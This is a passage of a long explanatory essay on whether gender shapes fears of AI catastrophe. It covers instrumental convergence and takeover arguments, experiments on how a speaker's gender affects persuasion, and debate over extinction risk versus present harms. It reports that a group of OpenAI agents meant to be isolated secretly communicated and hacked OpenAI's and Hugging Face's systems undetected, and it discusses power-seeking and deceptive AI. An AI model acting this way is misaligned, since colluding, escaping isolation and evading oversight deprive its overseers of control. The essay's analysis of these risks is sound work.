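Critics can still ask why a machine that pursues one quantity without limit should be the model of a very intelligent being. Kielos-Marçal mentions dolphins, with their sophisticated sonar, and mimosa plants, which can learn and remember, and suggests that AI may turn out to have a form of intelligence entirely its own. The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave, on the podcast The Good Robot, traces the history of the concept of intelligence from standardised testing to Silicon Valley and considers whose voices it has pushed aside.

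The idea of the maximiser draws heavily on economics. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to express their goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a score, and would act roughly like the rational agents in economic theory. Feminist economists had criticised that model of the agent long before. In *Beyond Economic Man*, a 1993 collection edited by Marianne Ferber and Julie Nelson, the sociologist Paula England argued that economists assume a "separative self", a person who is independent of others and whose wants others do not influence. She thought this assumption reflected a male ideal and ignored how much people depend on one another.

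England's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the idea of a maximiser describes people well. It may still describe future machines, as Omohundro predicted, and he had an argument for that. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with. An agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. To reject the prediction, a critic has to find a fault in this argument. Bostrom made a partial objection, observing that an agent that seldom meets anyone ready to exploit it loses little by being inconsistent and may save effort.

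What companies build also matters. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, engineers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that it scores higher. This does not prove that the finished system wants a high score, just as passing many exams does not prove that a student cares about marks. But companies are already optimising systems for numerical scores, and none is trying to sell one modelled on a mimosa plant.

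If a masculine business culture did lead companies to build single-minded machines when they could build something else, the danger of a takeover would be greater, and the men who warn of it would be right about the machines, whatever their motives. To reassure people, critics would need to show that companies can build useful AI of another kind and are likely to do so. Whether the origin of a belief can count against it is a separate question.

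### Objections that do not mention gender

Several objections to instrumental convergence have nothing to do with men or women. One is that machines may not have the sort of goals it requires. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book of that year, points out that he relies on the possibility of final goals that stay fixed and override everything else. The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI systems have anything similar. In *What Does AI Want?*, he objects that most takeover scenarios assume autonomous agents with unified goals "just like us". He thinks that a language model's apparent deception is no more real than the love a chatbot declares. He may well be right about the model's inner life, but a system that copied the behaviour of a power-hungry person closely enough could do the same damage without wanting anything.

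In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker called scenarios like the paperclip story self-refuting. He said they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but cannot work out what its makers meant. He argued that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends, so a truly intelligent machine would not make this mistake.

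The usual reply uses Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A machine could understand that people don't want to be turned into paperclips and do it anyway, because its goal is to make paperclips. Pinker's objection is stronger if engineers can build a machine whose goal is to follow people's intentions. Today's language models interpret everyday requests sensibly, but it is hard to tell whether a model is trying to do what people want or has only learned to produce answers they approve of.

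The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) examined four further challenges in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. The first concerns goals that contradict themselves, such as an intelligent machine's goal of being stupid. The second, raised by the physicist Max Tegmark, is that a goal stated in human concepts might stop making sense to a machine that understands the world as particles. The third is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If anyone who understood such facts would want to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent machine might become good. The fourth is that humans are intelligent but don't seem to have one clear and stable final goal, so perhaps machines wouldn't either. Häggström found none of these conclusive, but thought they were reasons for caution about predictions based on the theory.

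Bostrom had anticipated the moral objection. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting and planning, and he thought a machine could excel at both but lack whatever makes moral facts motivating.

Mathematical work gives the thesis partial support. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many simplified environments, most goals make it best to keep one's options open, which usually means staying switched on. But they studied agents that always choose the best action, which real training does not produce. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would lean towards preserving their desires, keeping more choices for later and leaving less to chance. He did not find a general tendency towards the other behaviour on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring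 resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

An AI takeover would also face practical obstacles. In *Enlightenment Now* Pinker quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still have to get it made, using factories, energy and materials from all over the world. An AI that depends on people for all this has a strong reason to keep them alive and working. How long it would have that reason depends on how soon robots could replace them.

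### Slow progress and careful engineers

In 2015, Pinker briefly considered the worry that an AI might take over by accident if it were so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it ignored human safety. He answered that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions, and that progress was very slow. This answer depended on a forecast about AI progress rather than on a claim about evolution or men.

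The forecast was wrong. Pinker wrote in 2015 that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away". In 2018 he wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the things people can, although DeepMind and OpenAI were openly working towards it. Alexander lists later misjudgements in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. The next model in the series, GPT-4, could do it, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

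Pinker has acknowledged part of this. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his open letter. The second admission matters more for the projection argument, because he had relied on engineers' common sense to prevent accidents.

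His best evidence for that common sense came from other industries. In his essay on tech prophecy he noted that deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport had fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, as governments and engineers learned from the statistics. This kind of learning requires people to notice accidents and survive them. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and hacked into OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. Engineers can still learn from that incident, but a successful takeover might leave them no chance to correct their mistake.

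Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, interviewed Pinker in late November about whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Pinker still considers most extinction scenarios preposterous, but he now takes seriously the dangers of poorly controlled AI agents, bioterrorism and cyberattacks. He wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander also wants better safety research, but he would slow AI development through an international agreement as well.

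## Does the gender of a speaker or a machine change how threatening AI seems?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people get the same warning about AI catastrophe from either a man or a woman and then rate how dangerous AI is. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, such as climate change and economics, and from studies of how people respond to machines that seem male or female.

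Researchers have tested warnings about AI, but not in a way that isolates the speaker's gender. *Paper Summary* describes a study in which Americans and Dutch people answered questions before and after seeing news articles or videos about human extinction. The study recorded participants' gender, but everyone in a given test saw the same material, so no group heard the same words from someone of the other sex.

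It isn't clear how much the famous warnings changed public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reviewed the publicity since ChatGPT's release, including the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had increased public interest. If the warnings had little effect, the gender of the people giving them can't have mattered much. However, that finding predates the alarm of September 2026.

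### How source effects work

The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published a classic demonstration of a source effect in 1951. They gave students articles on four topics, including whether anyone could build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students thought the submarine article was by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the work on the atomic bomb, while others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across the four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they distrusted it. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its author.

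Hovland divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, or roughly whether the speaker knows the truth and whether they are telling it. A speaker's gender could affect either. It could also affect how hostile the message sounds, which is what critics of male doomers usually have in mind.

If listeners trust a woman more, her warning should make AI seem more dangerous, because more of them will believe it. But a man's warning might make listeners picture a more aggressive machine if they hear aggression in his voice. Most of the published experiments measure credibility or persuasion, so they provide little evidence about perceived hostility.

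### Male and female experts

One of the largest experiments included a question about AI. Sievertsen and Smith (2024), in *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap?*, asked 3,027 Americans for their views on ten economic statements. Beside each statement, participants saw one economist's name, photograph, university and opinion. All the economists were professors at leading American universities, and their opinions were real ones from a University of Chicago panel. The researchers matched every woman's opinion with the same opinion from a man, so any difference in persuasion could not come from the opinions themselves.

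Participants matched a male economist's answer 33.5% of the time and a female economist's about 1.1 percentage points more often. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, so the researchers also measured how far opinions moved. When a male economist's opinion was one point higher on a five-point scale, participants' opinions were 0.155 points higher on average. For a female economist, the figure was 0.188, about 20% more. Even if an economist moved from "uncertain" to "strongly agree", a woman would shift participants' opinions by only 0.07 points more than a man would.

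Male and female participants responded similarly to the economists' gender. The women's advantage disappeared among Republicans and among people aged 65 and over. In the published version of the study, Sievertsen and Smith also found that it disappeared when they removed the experts' credentials. One explanation is that people assume a woman who has reached the top of a mostly male profession must be especially good. This assumption could also help a well-known female AI researcher, since women are rare at the top of AI too, but it wouldn't help an unknown campaigner.

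In the experiment, the statement about AI was that it would substantially raise economic growth. Agreeing with this is close to the opposite of fearing AI, and persuading someone of an economic forecast may be different from frightening them.

*No Gender Bias in Audience Perceptions of Male and Female Experts* (Greve-Poulsen, Larsen and colleagues, 2023), a study of about 2,000 voters in Denmark, found that male and female experts changed readers' attitudes equally and that readers rated them as equally competent. Some participants read two news articles, one on euthanasia and one on entrepreneurship, that quoted either a man or a woman as the expert, according to University Post's *New study*. A control group answered questions about the topics without reading the articles. Larsen warned against applying the result to radio or television, where a voice or face makes gender much more noticeable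 than a name in print.

*Gendered Science Communication* partly fills that gap. In this American experiment, 645 people heard the same message about climate change from a male or female speaker with a higher or lower voice. The speakers were about equally effective at changing beliefs. But the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between male and female speakers. With roughly 320 people hearing each gender, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 0.22 standard deviations.

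Climate change is probably the closest comparison with AI, because scientists are also warning the public about a large, uncertain danger that many people dispute. Bundi, Hanimann and colleagues (2024), in *The future might be female*, showed 1,854 Swiss citizens factually correct statements about the consequences of climate change and varied the gender and discipline of the expert. Participants found the female experts slightly more credible, contrary to what the researchers had expected. This was mainly due to female participants, as male participants rated male and female experts about the same.

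Liking may be part of the explanation. *Why Science Should Have a Female Face*, an experiment by Hubner and Bullock with 958 people, found that messages from female scientists raised trust in science, apparently because people liked the women more and therefore saw them as more competent. The analysis can't prove that liking came first, since people might also like scientists more because they seem competent.

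Forecasts by institutions may work similarly. Sievertsen and Smith cite an experiment by Francesco D'Acunto and colleagues in which Americans saw forecasts from the committee that sets US interest rates. The forecasts influenced people's own expectations more when shown with a picture of a white woman or a Black man from the committee than with a picture of a white man. D'Acunto and colleagues were interested in how diverse the committee seemed, so the result may reflect trust in the institution more than trust in a particular speaker.

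None of these experiments suggests that people find an expert's message more convincing because a man delivers it. If the results applied to AI, replacing the famous men with equally senior women who used the same words would leave public fear about the same or raise it slightly, so it might not help critics who want AI to seem less frightening.

### Angry men and angry women

A speaker's gender might matter more when the speaker is emotional. Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann published the best-known experiments on this in 2008 as "Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?" Participants watched videos in which actors playing job applicants said that losing an important account had made them angry or sad. On average, viewers would have paid the angry man almost $38,000 a year, the angry woman about $23,500, and the sad man and sad woman around $30,000 each. Viewers tended to attribute a woman's anger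 to her personality and a man's to his circumstances. When the applicant gave an outside reason for the anger, the gap between men and women disappeared.

That last result matters for the AI debate because someone who is angry about extinction risk has usually just explained why. Viewers might therefore judge an angry man and an angry woman more equally than viewers of the original job interview did.

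In a 2015 experiment on influence, Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene had 210 people watch a 17-minute video about a murder trial, choose a verdict and discuss it online with what seemed to be five other jurors, according to Women's Agenda's *Angry men are more influential than angry women*. The researchers had scripted the discussion so that four jurors with gender-neutral names agreed with the participant and the fifth, called Jason or Alicia, disagreed.

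Time reports that 18% of participants changed their verdict when Jason was angry, but none did when Alicia was. Her anger made participants about 13% more confident in their original opinion, although she and Jason used the same words and the same number of capital letters. Someone who warns a sceptical audience about AI catastrophe is in a similar position, which suggests that anger could help a man spread alarm and stop a woman from doing so.

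However, the 18% comes from a small sample. If the 210 participants were split equally between Jason and Alicia and between angry, fearful and unemotional messages, about 35 people saw each version, and Jason's anger changed about six verdicts. A follow-up, *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger* (Jay, Salerno and Peter-Hagene, 2017), again found that anger reduced women's influence, and found the same for Black speakers. But some of the same researchers ran it, using the same kind of mock jury.

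Most later experiments on anger at work have not found the penalty for women. *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger* (McCormick-Huhn and Shields, 2021) reports four studies, with 1,095 participants in total, that used comic-strip stories about an angry employee. Participants judged angry Black and white women more favourably than angry white men. The researchers ran the studies in early 2018, during the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, and suspected that news coverage had made women's anger seem more justified. Participants' interest in the news and beliefs about sexism at work affected the results, which fits that explanation.

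The researchers also excluded 329 people, 190 of them for misidentifying a character's gender or race. Excluding people after they have seen the story can leave the groups no longer comparable, because people who notice gender may also have stronger views about it.

*Anger at work* (2024), by Roni Porat and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, reports four experiments in which 3,852 people read about a worker called John or Amanda. Porat and Paluck published their plans before collecting the data and included everyone who finished. In the first experiment, the worker either shouted or spoke sadly about a colleague who had opened a laptop in a meeting. On an 11-point scale of how much status the worker deserved, angry workers averaged 5.58 and sad workers 6.37. The worker's gender made no difference in this experiment or the next two.

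The fourth experiment used a story close to the one in the 2008 experiments. This time gender mattered, but in the opposite direction. Participants gave the angry man the least status (5.89), compared with 6.45 for the angry woman and just over 6.6 for the sad man and woman. They also thought the angry man had less self-control. This is the closest these studies come to showing that a man's anger seems more threatening, but the evidence is weak. A result this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time, well above the 0.4% threshold that Porat and Paluck had calculated to allow for the number of tests in the experiment.

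The double standard may also vary between countries. Adiati and Anindito (2022), in *Who Respects an Angry Woman*, did find it in Indonesia.

The best evidence on warnings about a global danger comes from two climate experiments in *Emotional researchers or emotional audiences?* (2023). In the first, a nationally representative sample of 2,046 people read about a male or female climate researcher who was angry, sad or unemotional. The researcher's gender had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with emotion. People trusted information from angry researchers slightly less, but the second experiment, with 1,219 people, did not replicate this. Participants' own feelings about the climate mattered far more than the researcher's. Those who were already angry or sad about it took the researcher more seriously and trusted the information more.

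If people respond to AI warnings the same way, a listener's existing fear will affect the response much more than the speaker's gender does. But participants in the climate experiments read descriptions of the anger, while people who watch a video can see a clenched jaw or hear a raised voice. The experiments also measured trust in the researcher, not how dangerous participants thought climate change was.

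### The AI scientist in films

Films have long given people an idea of who builds AI. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) counted 116 AI scientists in 86 of 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020. Only nine (8%) were women, and they tended to have low status and a good chance of being killed. The men included Frankenstein-like figures who set out to create new life, as in *Metropolis* (1927) and *Ex Machina* (2014).

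The researchers compare the 8% with the share of real AI professionals who are women, which is 22%. At that rate, the films would have had about 26 female scientists instead of nine. But the 22% figure is recent and the films cover a century, so part of the gap may reflect how few women worked in computing when the older films came out.

Cave and colleagues were mainly concerned that films might put women off careers in AI. The University of Cambridge links their findings to "brilliance bias", the tendency to associate exceptional intelligence with men. The films may also affect fear. A man who says on television that he helped to create something that may destroy humanity fits the story audiences know from *Frankenstein* better than a woman who says the same. That might make the man's warning more vivid, or make it sound like science fiction. The study examined what was on screen and did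 not test viewers, so it can't show which.

Films also associate danger with both male and female machines. The computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts has a man's voice, while the robot that stirs up a riot in *Metropolis* and the one that kills its maker in *Ex Machina* both look like women.

### Do people think of AI as male?

When ChatGPT was new, people tended to think of it as male. "ChatGPT is more likely to be perceived as male than female", a 2023 paper by Jared Wong and Jin Kim, reports this from five preregistered studies with 1,552 participants. They did so whether they rated the chatbot on a scale or gave it a name, and whether or not they had just seen it summarise a text. People became more likely to see it as female when the researchers showed it giving emotional support.

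That was an early, text-only chatbot, and many people now talk to AI systems aloud. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) tested newer systems. Participants had five three-minute conversations, each with a different AI agent, and rated how masculine or feminine each agent sounded. They weren't allowed to ask about its gender. When the researchers told an agent to perform neither gender, participants rated it as slightly masculine. The tendency to perceive AI as male therefore remains, but it is small, and the study measured it in ordinary conversations rather than discussions of AI's dangers.

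Small changes in wording can also affect which gender people attribute to a chatbot. Japanese has several words for "I", some of which sound masculine or feminine. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), researchers varied which of these words ChatGPT used, and participants' perceptions of its gender changed accordingly. When it used a formal "I" that the researchers expected to sound neutral, participants found it somewhat feminine, perhaps because it was so polite. Many participants were women, and some may have seen the chatbot as similar to themselves. Still, we shouldn't assume that people everywhere think of AI as male by default.

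Even when people see a machine as male or female, they don't necessarily find it threatening. In 1997 Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green found that people took praise from a computer more seriously when it had a male voice. In 2012 Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel showed people a picture of a robot's head with either short or long hair. Participants saw the short-haired "male" robot as more assertive and the long-haired "female" one as warmer and more caring.

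Studies suggest that a machine's gender affects stereotypes more than acceptance. Giulia Perugia and Dominika Lisy reviewed 35 papers on humanoid robots from 2005 to 2021, with 3,902 participants in all, and concluded that a robot's apparent gender influenced which stereotypes people applied to it but not how much they liked or accepted it. In 2021, however, Sylvie Borau and colleagues found in experiments with chatbots that people preferred female bots to male ones because they saw them as warmer and more human. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) also reports that participants found an assistant with a feminine voice more humanlike than one with a masculine voice, though only about 40 people took part. All of these tests used robots or assistants far less capable than current AI, and a machine that people consider warm when it helps them shop might not reassure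 them if it controlled a power grid.

*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) measured suspicion more directly. In it, 402 people played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Like the two AI companies deciding whether to rush a release, each player had a reason to betray the other. A player might refuse to cooperate because they expected betrayal or because they hoped to exploit a trusting partner. Players were more inclined to distrust an AI labelled male than a human with the same label, and more inclined to exploit an AI labelled female than a human with that label.

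That result fits the idea that a male machine seems more threatening, and only the label could have produced it. But the players risked losing only a few points in a game. Someone who expects a male-labelled chatbot to cheat may still think AI has no chance of taking over the world.

Researchers have only begun to study how dominant machines sound. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) examined how listeners judged attractiveness and dominance in AI-generated voices, and its researchers knew of no earlier work on the question. Studies of personality suggest that the choice of voice matters a great deal. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), listeners heard two female and two male voices generated to differ in extroversion. They heard a clear difference between the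 two female voices but not between the two male voices, so comparing just one female voice with one male voice could give a different result depending on which were used.

Giving a machine a gender may also change how it behaves. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may attribute different personalities to agents that differ only in voice, but it also cites research in which giving a model a gender changed its judgements. If people find a chatbot called David more threatening than one called Emma, researchers need to check that the two gave the same answers. The simplest solution is to have both follow the same fixed script.

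### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the claim about speakers with an online survey. They would write two warnings of the same length, giving the same chance of human extinction, such as 10% within 20 years. One would frame the risk as a contest, in which AI systems try to seize power and outwit the people resisting them. The other would frame it as an accident, in which the systems pursue a badly chosen goal and destroy humanity as a side effect. Each participant would see one warning, at random, from either a man or a woman, which makes four groups. A fifth group would see no warning, so that researchers could tell whether any of the warnings changed people's minds.

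In an experiment on whether a speaker's gender changes how threatening AI seems, the speakers would need the same job title, similar clothes and the same speaking speed. Using only one man and one woman would be a mistake, because people vary in how persuasive they are. If this variation had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale used to measure threat, a randomly chosen man and woman would typically differ by about 0.14 on that scale for reasons unrelated to gender. Recruiting more participants would not fix this. The researchers would need many speakers of each gender, or software that turned one recording into convincing male and female versions.

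After the warning, participants would estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction and rate how much it frightened them. They would also rate the speaker's expertise, honesty and aggressiveness, because different effects of gender could cancel out in the fear ratings. Suppose people found the women more credible but the men more aggressive, and each impression made AI seem more dangerous by the same amount. Average fear would then be the same for male and female speakers, and researchers who measured only fear would wrongly conclude that the speaker's gender didn't affect how people received the warning.

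Participants could also choose a name or pronoun for the AI in the warning. If those who heard the warning from a man were more likely to call the AI "he", that would be some evidence that male speakers make audiences imagine a male machine.

The published experiments suggest that any effect would be small, so the sample would have to be large. A reasonable target is a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had heard the more frightening speaker would be more afraid than one who had heard the other about 53% of the time. The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

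n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (80% power). The squared sum is about 7.85, so with d = 0.1 the researchers need 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people who hear a man and 1,570 who hear a woman. Half of each group would see the contest framing and half the accident framing.

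The table gives the total for this and three other goals, leaving out the people who see no warning.

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 between male and female speakers | 785 |
| A difference of 0.1 between male and female speakers | 3,140 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because threat and credibility are both main outcomes | 3,800 |
| A change of 0.1 in the effect of the speaker's gender when the framing changes from accident to contest | 12,560 |

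The last goal needs four times as many people as the second because it compares two differences that are each uncertain. It is also closest to what many critics believe, that men sound especially menacing when they describe AI as a rival. Researchers with a smaller budget could look for a bigger change, such as 0.2, which would need only 3,140 people.

If 3,140 people took part and the average threat was the same for male and female speakers, the margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations either way, which would rule out all but a very small effect from a single warning. The climate experiment with 2,046 people found no difference, but it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed an effect of the size in the table.

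Years of news may affect people differently than a single warning does. Men receive about four in five expert citations in American coverage of AI, and the Shorenstein Center found that few people often encounter women as experts in that coverage. A tiny effect could build up through repetition, or it could fade within weeks, as it did for Hovland and Weiss's students. Researchers could test this by sending participants a short video every week for two months, showing some people only men, some only women and some a mixture, then asking about AI again a month after the last video.

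## Does the gender balance of the field affect which AI risks get attention?

Kate Crawford's 2016 essay is still one of the clearest statements of the agenda effect. Writing about affluent white men, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she suggested that "perhaps for them" the biggest threat was an artificially intelligent "apex predator". In the New York Times, she called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were building into everyday software.

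Her argument assumes that people worry most about dangers that could affect them, and that the most prominent speakers determine what everyone else hears about and funds. Either assumption could be wrong. Many men might worry about harms to women, and a famous man's fears might add to public concerns without displacing others.

### Women who warned earlier

In 2023 critics tied the argument to particular people. Geoffrey Hinton appeared on the front page of the New York Times that May, warning about the technology he had helped create. In August Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) profiled five women who had warned for years about other dangers. One of them, Timnit Gebru, co-led Google's ethical AI group and worked on a paper about how large language models pick up prejudice from text on the internet. Google told her to take its employees' names off the paper,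 and she left the company in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She and Joy Buolamwini had also tested facial-analysis software and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for white men.

Some of Gebru's supporters resented the welcome Hinton received. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out when Gebru lost her job, according to Fortune (2023). Thalen, in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, contrasted the praise for Hinton with the harassment female colleagues had faced. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he had chosen not to comment because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case.

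Gebru and Buolamwini warned the public before Hinton did, but about discrimination rather than extinction. Nick Bostrom had been writing since at least 2003 about machines that might destroy humanity. Not everyone ignored the women. In 2019 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the software of the three companies in the original study and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. In 2023 Buolamwini told President Biden about her concerns in person.

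Writers have since repeated the complaint with newer examples. Daily Maverick's *Forget future existential threats* (2026) argues that the panic about rogue AI may distract from violence against women. It cites a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute study that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes. Of the models the researchers analysed, 96% targeted identifiable women. The article adds that because so few women work in AI, the people who set standards seldom suffer the abuse themselves. Crawford criticised men who fear AI, but in *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance* (2026), Bama Athreya criticises men who build it for profit. She compares AI to the Wild West, a frontier run by men chasing "personal jackpots".

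The public seems to share part of this view. Men and women in the Shorenstein Center's survey agreed that AI development represents men's needs better, according to Mother Jones. The survey measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether having more women in the field would change anything.

### A danger to everyone

People who warn of catastrophe reply that extinction would kill as many women as men, and the poor along with the rich. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that bias and discrimination need urgent attention, but that being replaced by a more intelligent machine is a more serious threat to humanity. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average,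 roughly the toll of the Second World War, though a critic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt the 1% estimate.

The reply rebuts the charge that extinction is only a rich man's problem, but it doesn't explain why rich men might give it more attention than other people do. Rumman Chowdhury, who led an ethics team at Twitter until Elon Musk took over the company, told Rolling Stone it was unsurprising that doomers tend to be white, male and well off. Such people, she said, seldom suffer from structural inequality and so have fewer other things to fear.

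Suppose two people both think they have a 2% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. One has no other serious worries about the technology. The other has a 10% chance of losing her home because of a mistake by software that decides who gets housing benefit, and she has to deal with that first. They would disagree about which AI risk matters most, even though they agree on their chance of dying in a catastrophe.

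Beth Barnes, Katja Grace and other women lead work on catastrophic risk, so men are not the only people who prioritize it. Men and women in the field could still differ on average, and finding out whether they do would require a survey.

### Priorities among effective altruists

The 2024 survey of effective altruists gives indirect evidence on this question. About 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. Around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and the same proportion rated global health and poverty that highly. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that women and non-binary respondents tended to rate climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did, but it does not list a gender difference for AI risks.

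Involvement in the movement mattered much more than gender. Highly engaged respondents wanted to give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the distant future and include work on global catastrophes. Less engaged respondents wanted to give them 29.7%. Being a man was only marginally associated with wanting to give these causes more.

Even if men and women had substantially different priorities, a more equal gender balance would have little effect on the movement's average. If they differed by about nine percentage points, as highly and less engaged people did, and the share of men fell from 69% to 50%, the average allocation to longtermist causes would fall by less than two points.

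Gender could still matter more than the survey suggests. First, newcomers may be more likely to stay involved if they share the movement's priorities. If women who care most about climate change attend a few meetings and leave, the women who stay will resemble the men, and a survey of members will miss much of the original difference. Second, the survey compared AI risks with causes such as malaria and animal welfare. It had no separate options for extinction and for deepfakes or biased software, so it could not measure the choice that Crawford described.

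Evidence from AI research more broadly is consistent with men and women having different interests. *Gender Diversity in AI Research* found that AI papers with female co-authors differed in research focus from papers without them. The interests of MATS applicants also differed by gender, but they were choosing among topics within AI safety, so their choices are weak evidence of how men and women would divide their time between catastrophic risks and present harms.

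### Safety papers and ethics papers

If separate communities worked on the two kinds of risk, and one had many more women, gender could affect how much attention each kind gets through the relative size and power of each community. The communities seem fairly separate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety included topics such as loss of control, deceptive behaviour and robustness, while ethics included topics such as fairness and accountability.

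They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out people with only one paper. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, compared with about half if they had paired up at random. People in different camps were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% with the camp labels shuffled.

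The split is less complete than it looks from the 83% figure, because 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields. Ethics was also about as well represented as safety at these conferences, with 2,959 papers purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety in the sample. Two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, which raised the ethics count, but much of the safety work was about reliability rather than human extinction.

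Roytburg and Miller did not record gender. Acuna and Liang estimated it from authors' names in *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*. They found that men were 67.6% of the authors at two AI ethics conferences from 2018 to 2020, compared with 78.8% at ten large computer science conferences. Men were about 72% of MATS applicants in summer 2024 and 84% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey. Women therefore probably make up a larger share of ethics researchers than of safety researchers, but men are the majority in both groups.

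Race doesn't follow the pattern in Crawford's essay either. Acuna and Liang estimated that 52% of authors at the ethics conferences were white, compared with 37% at the computer science conferences. One reason is that the ethics conferences had almost no authors based in China.

A difference in training could explain why women are more common in ethics research. Acuna and Liang found a wider mix of disciplines at the ethics conferences, including more medicine, economics, psychology and sociology. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists, 20% of them women, and 200 sociologists, 60% of them women, all study AI. Suppose also that 10% of the computer scientists and 60% of the sociologists work on discrimination, with no difference between men and women within either discipline. Overall, 29% of the women and 15% of the men would then be working on discrimination.

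In that case, hiring more female computer scientists would not change the agenda, but hiring sociologists of either sex would. Gender might still matter if it affects what people study at university. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare men and women with the same degree who work for similar employers. Employers may also influence the agenda. Google was the most common affiliation at both kinds of conference in Acuna and Liang's data, and a company that funds both kinds of research can expand one and cut the other without changing how many women it employs.

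### Does alarm about extinction crowd out present harms?

Even if men give more attention to extinction, women lose out only if this takes attention away from something else. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke this distraction argument into premises and found gaps in several. One version holds that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment and diverts attention from current harms. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and rapid development then made people more worried about extinction. They accept that technology executives who oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

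Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument on the public in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content rather than style.

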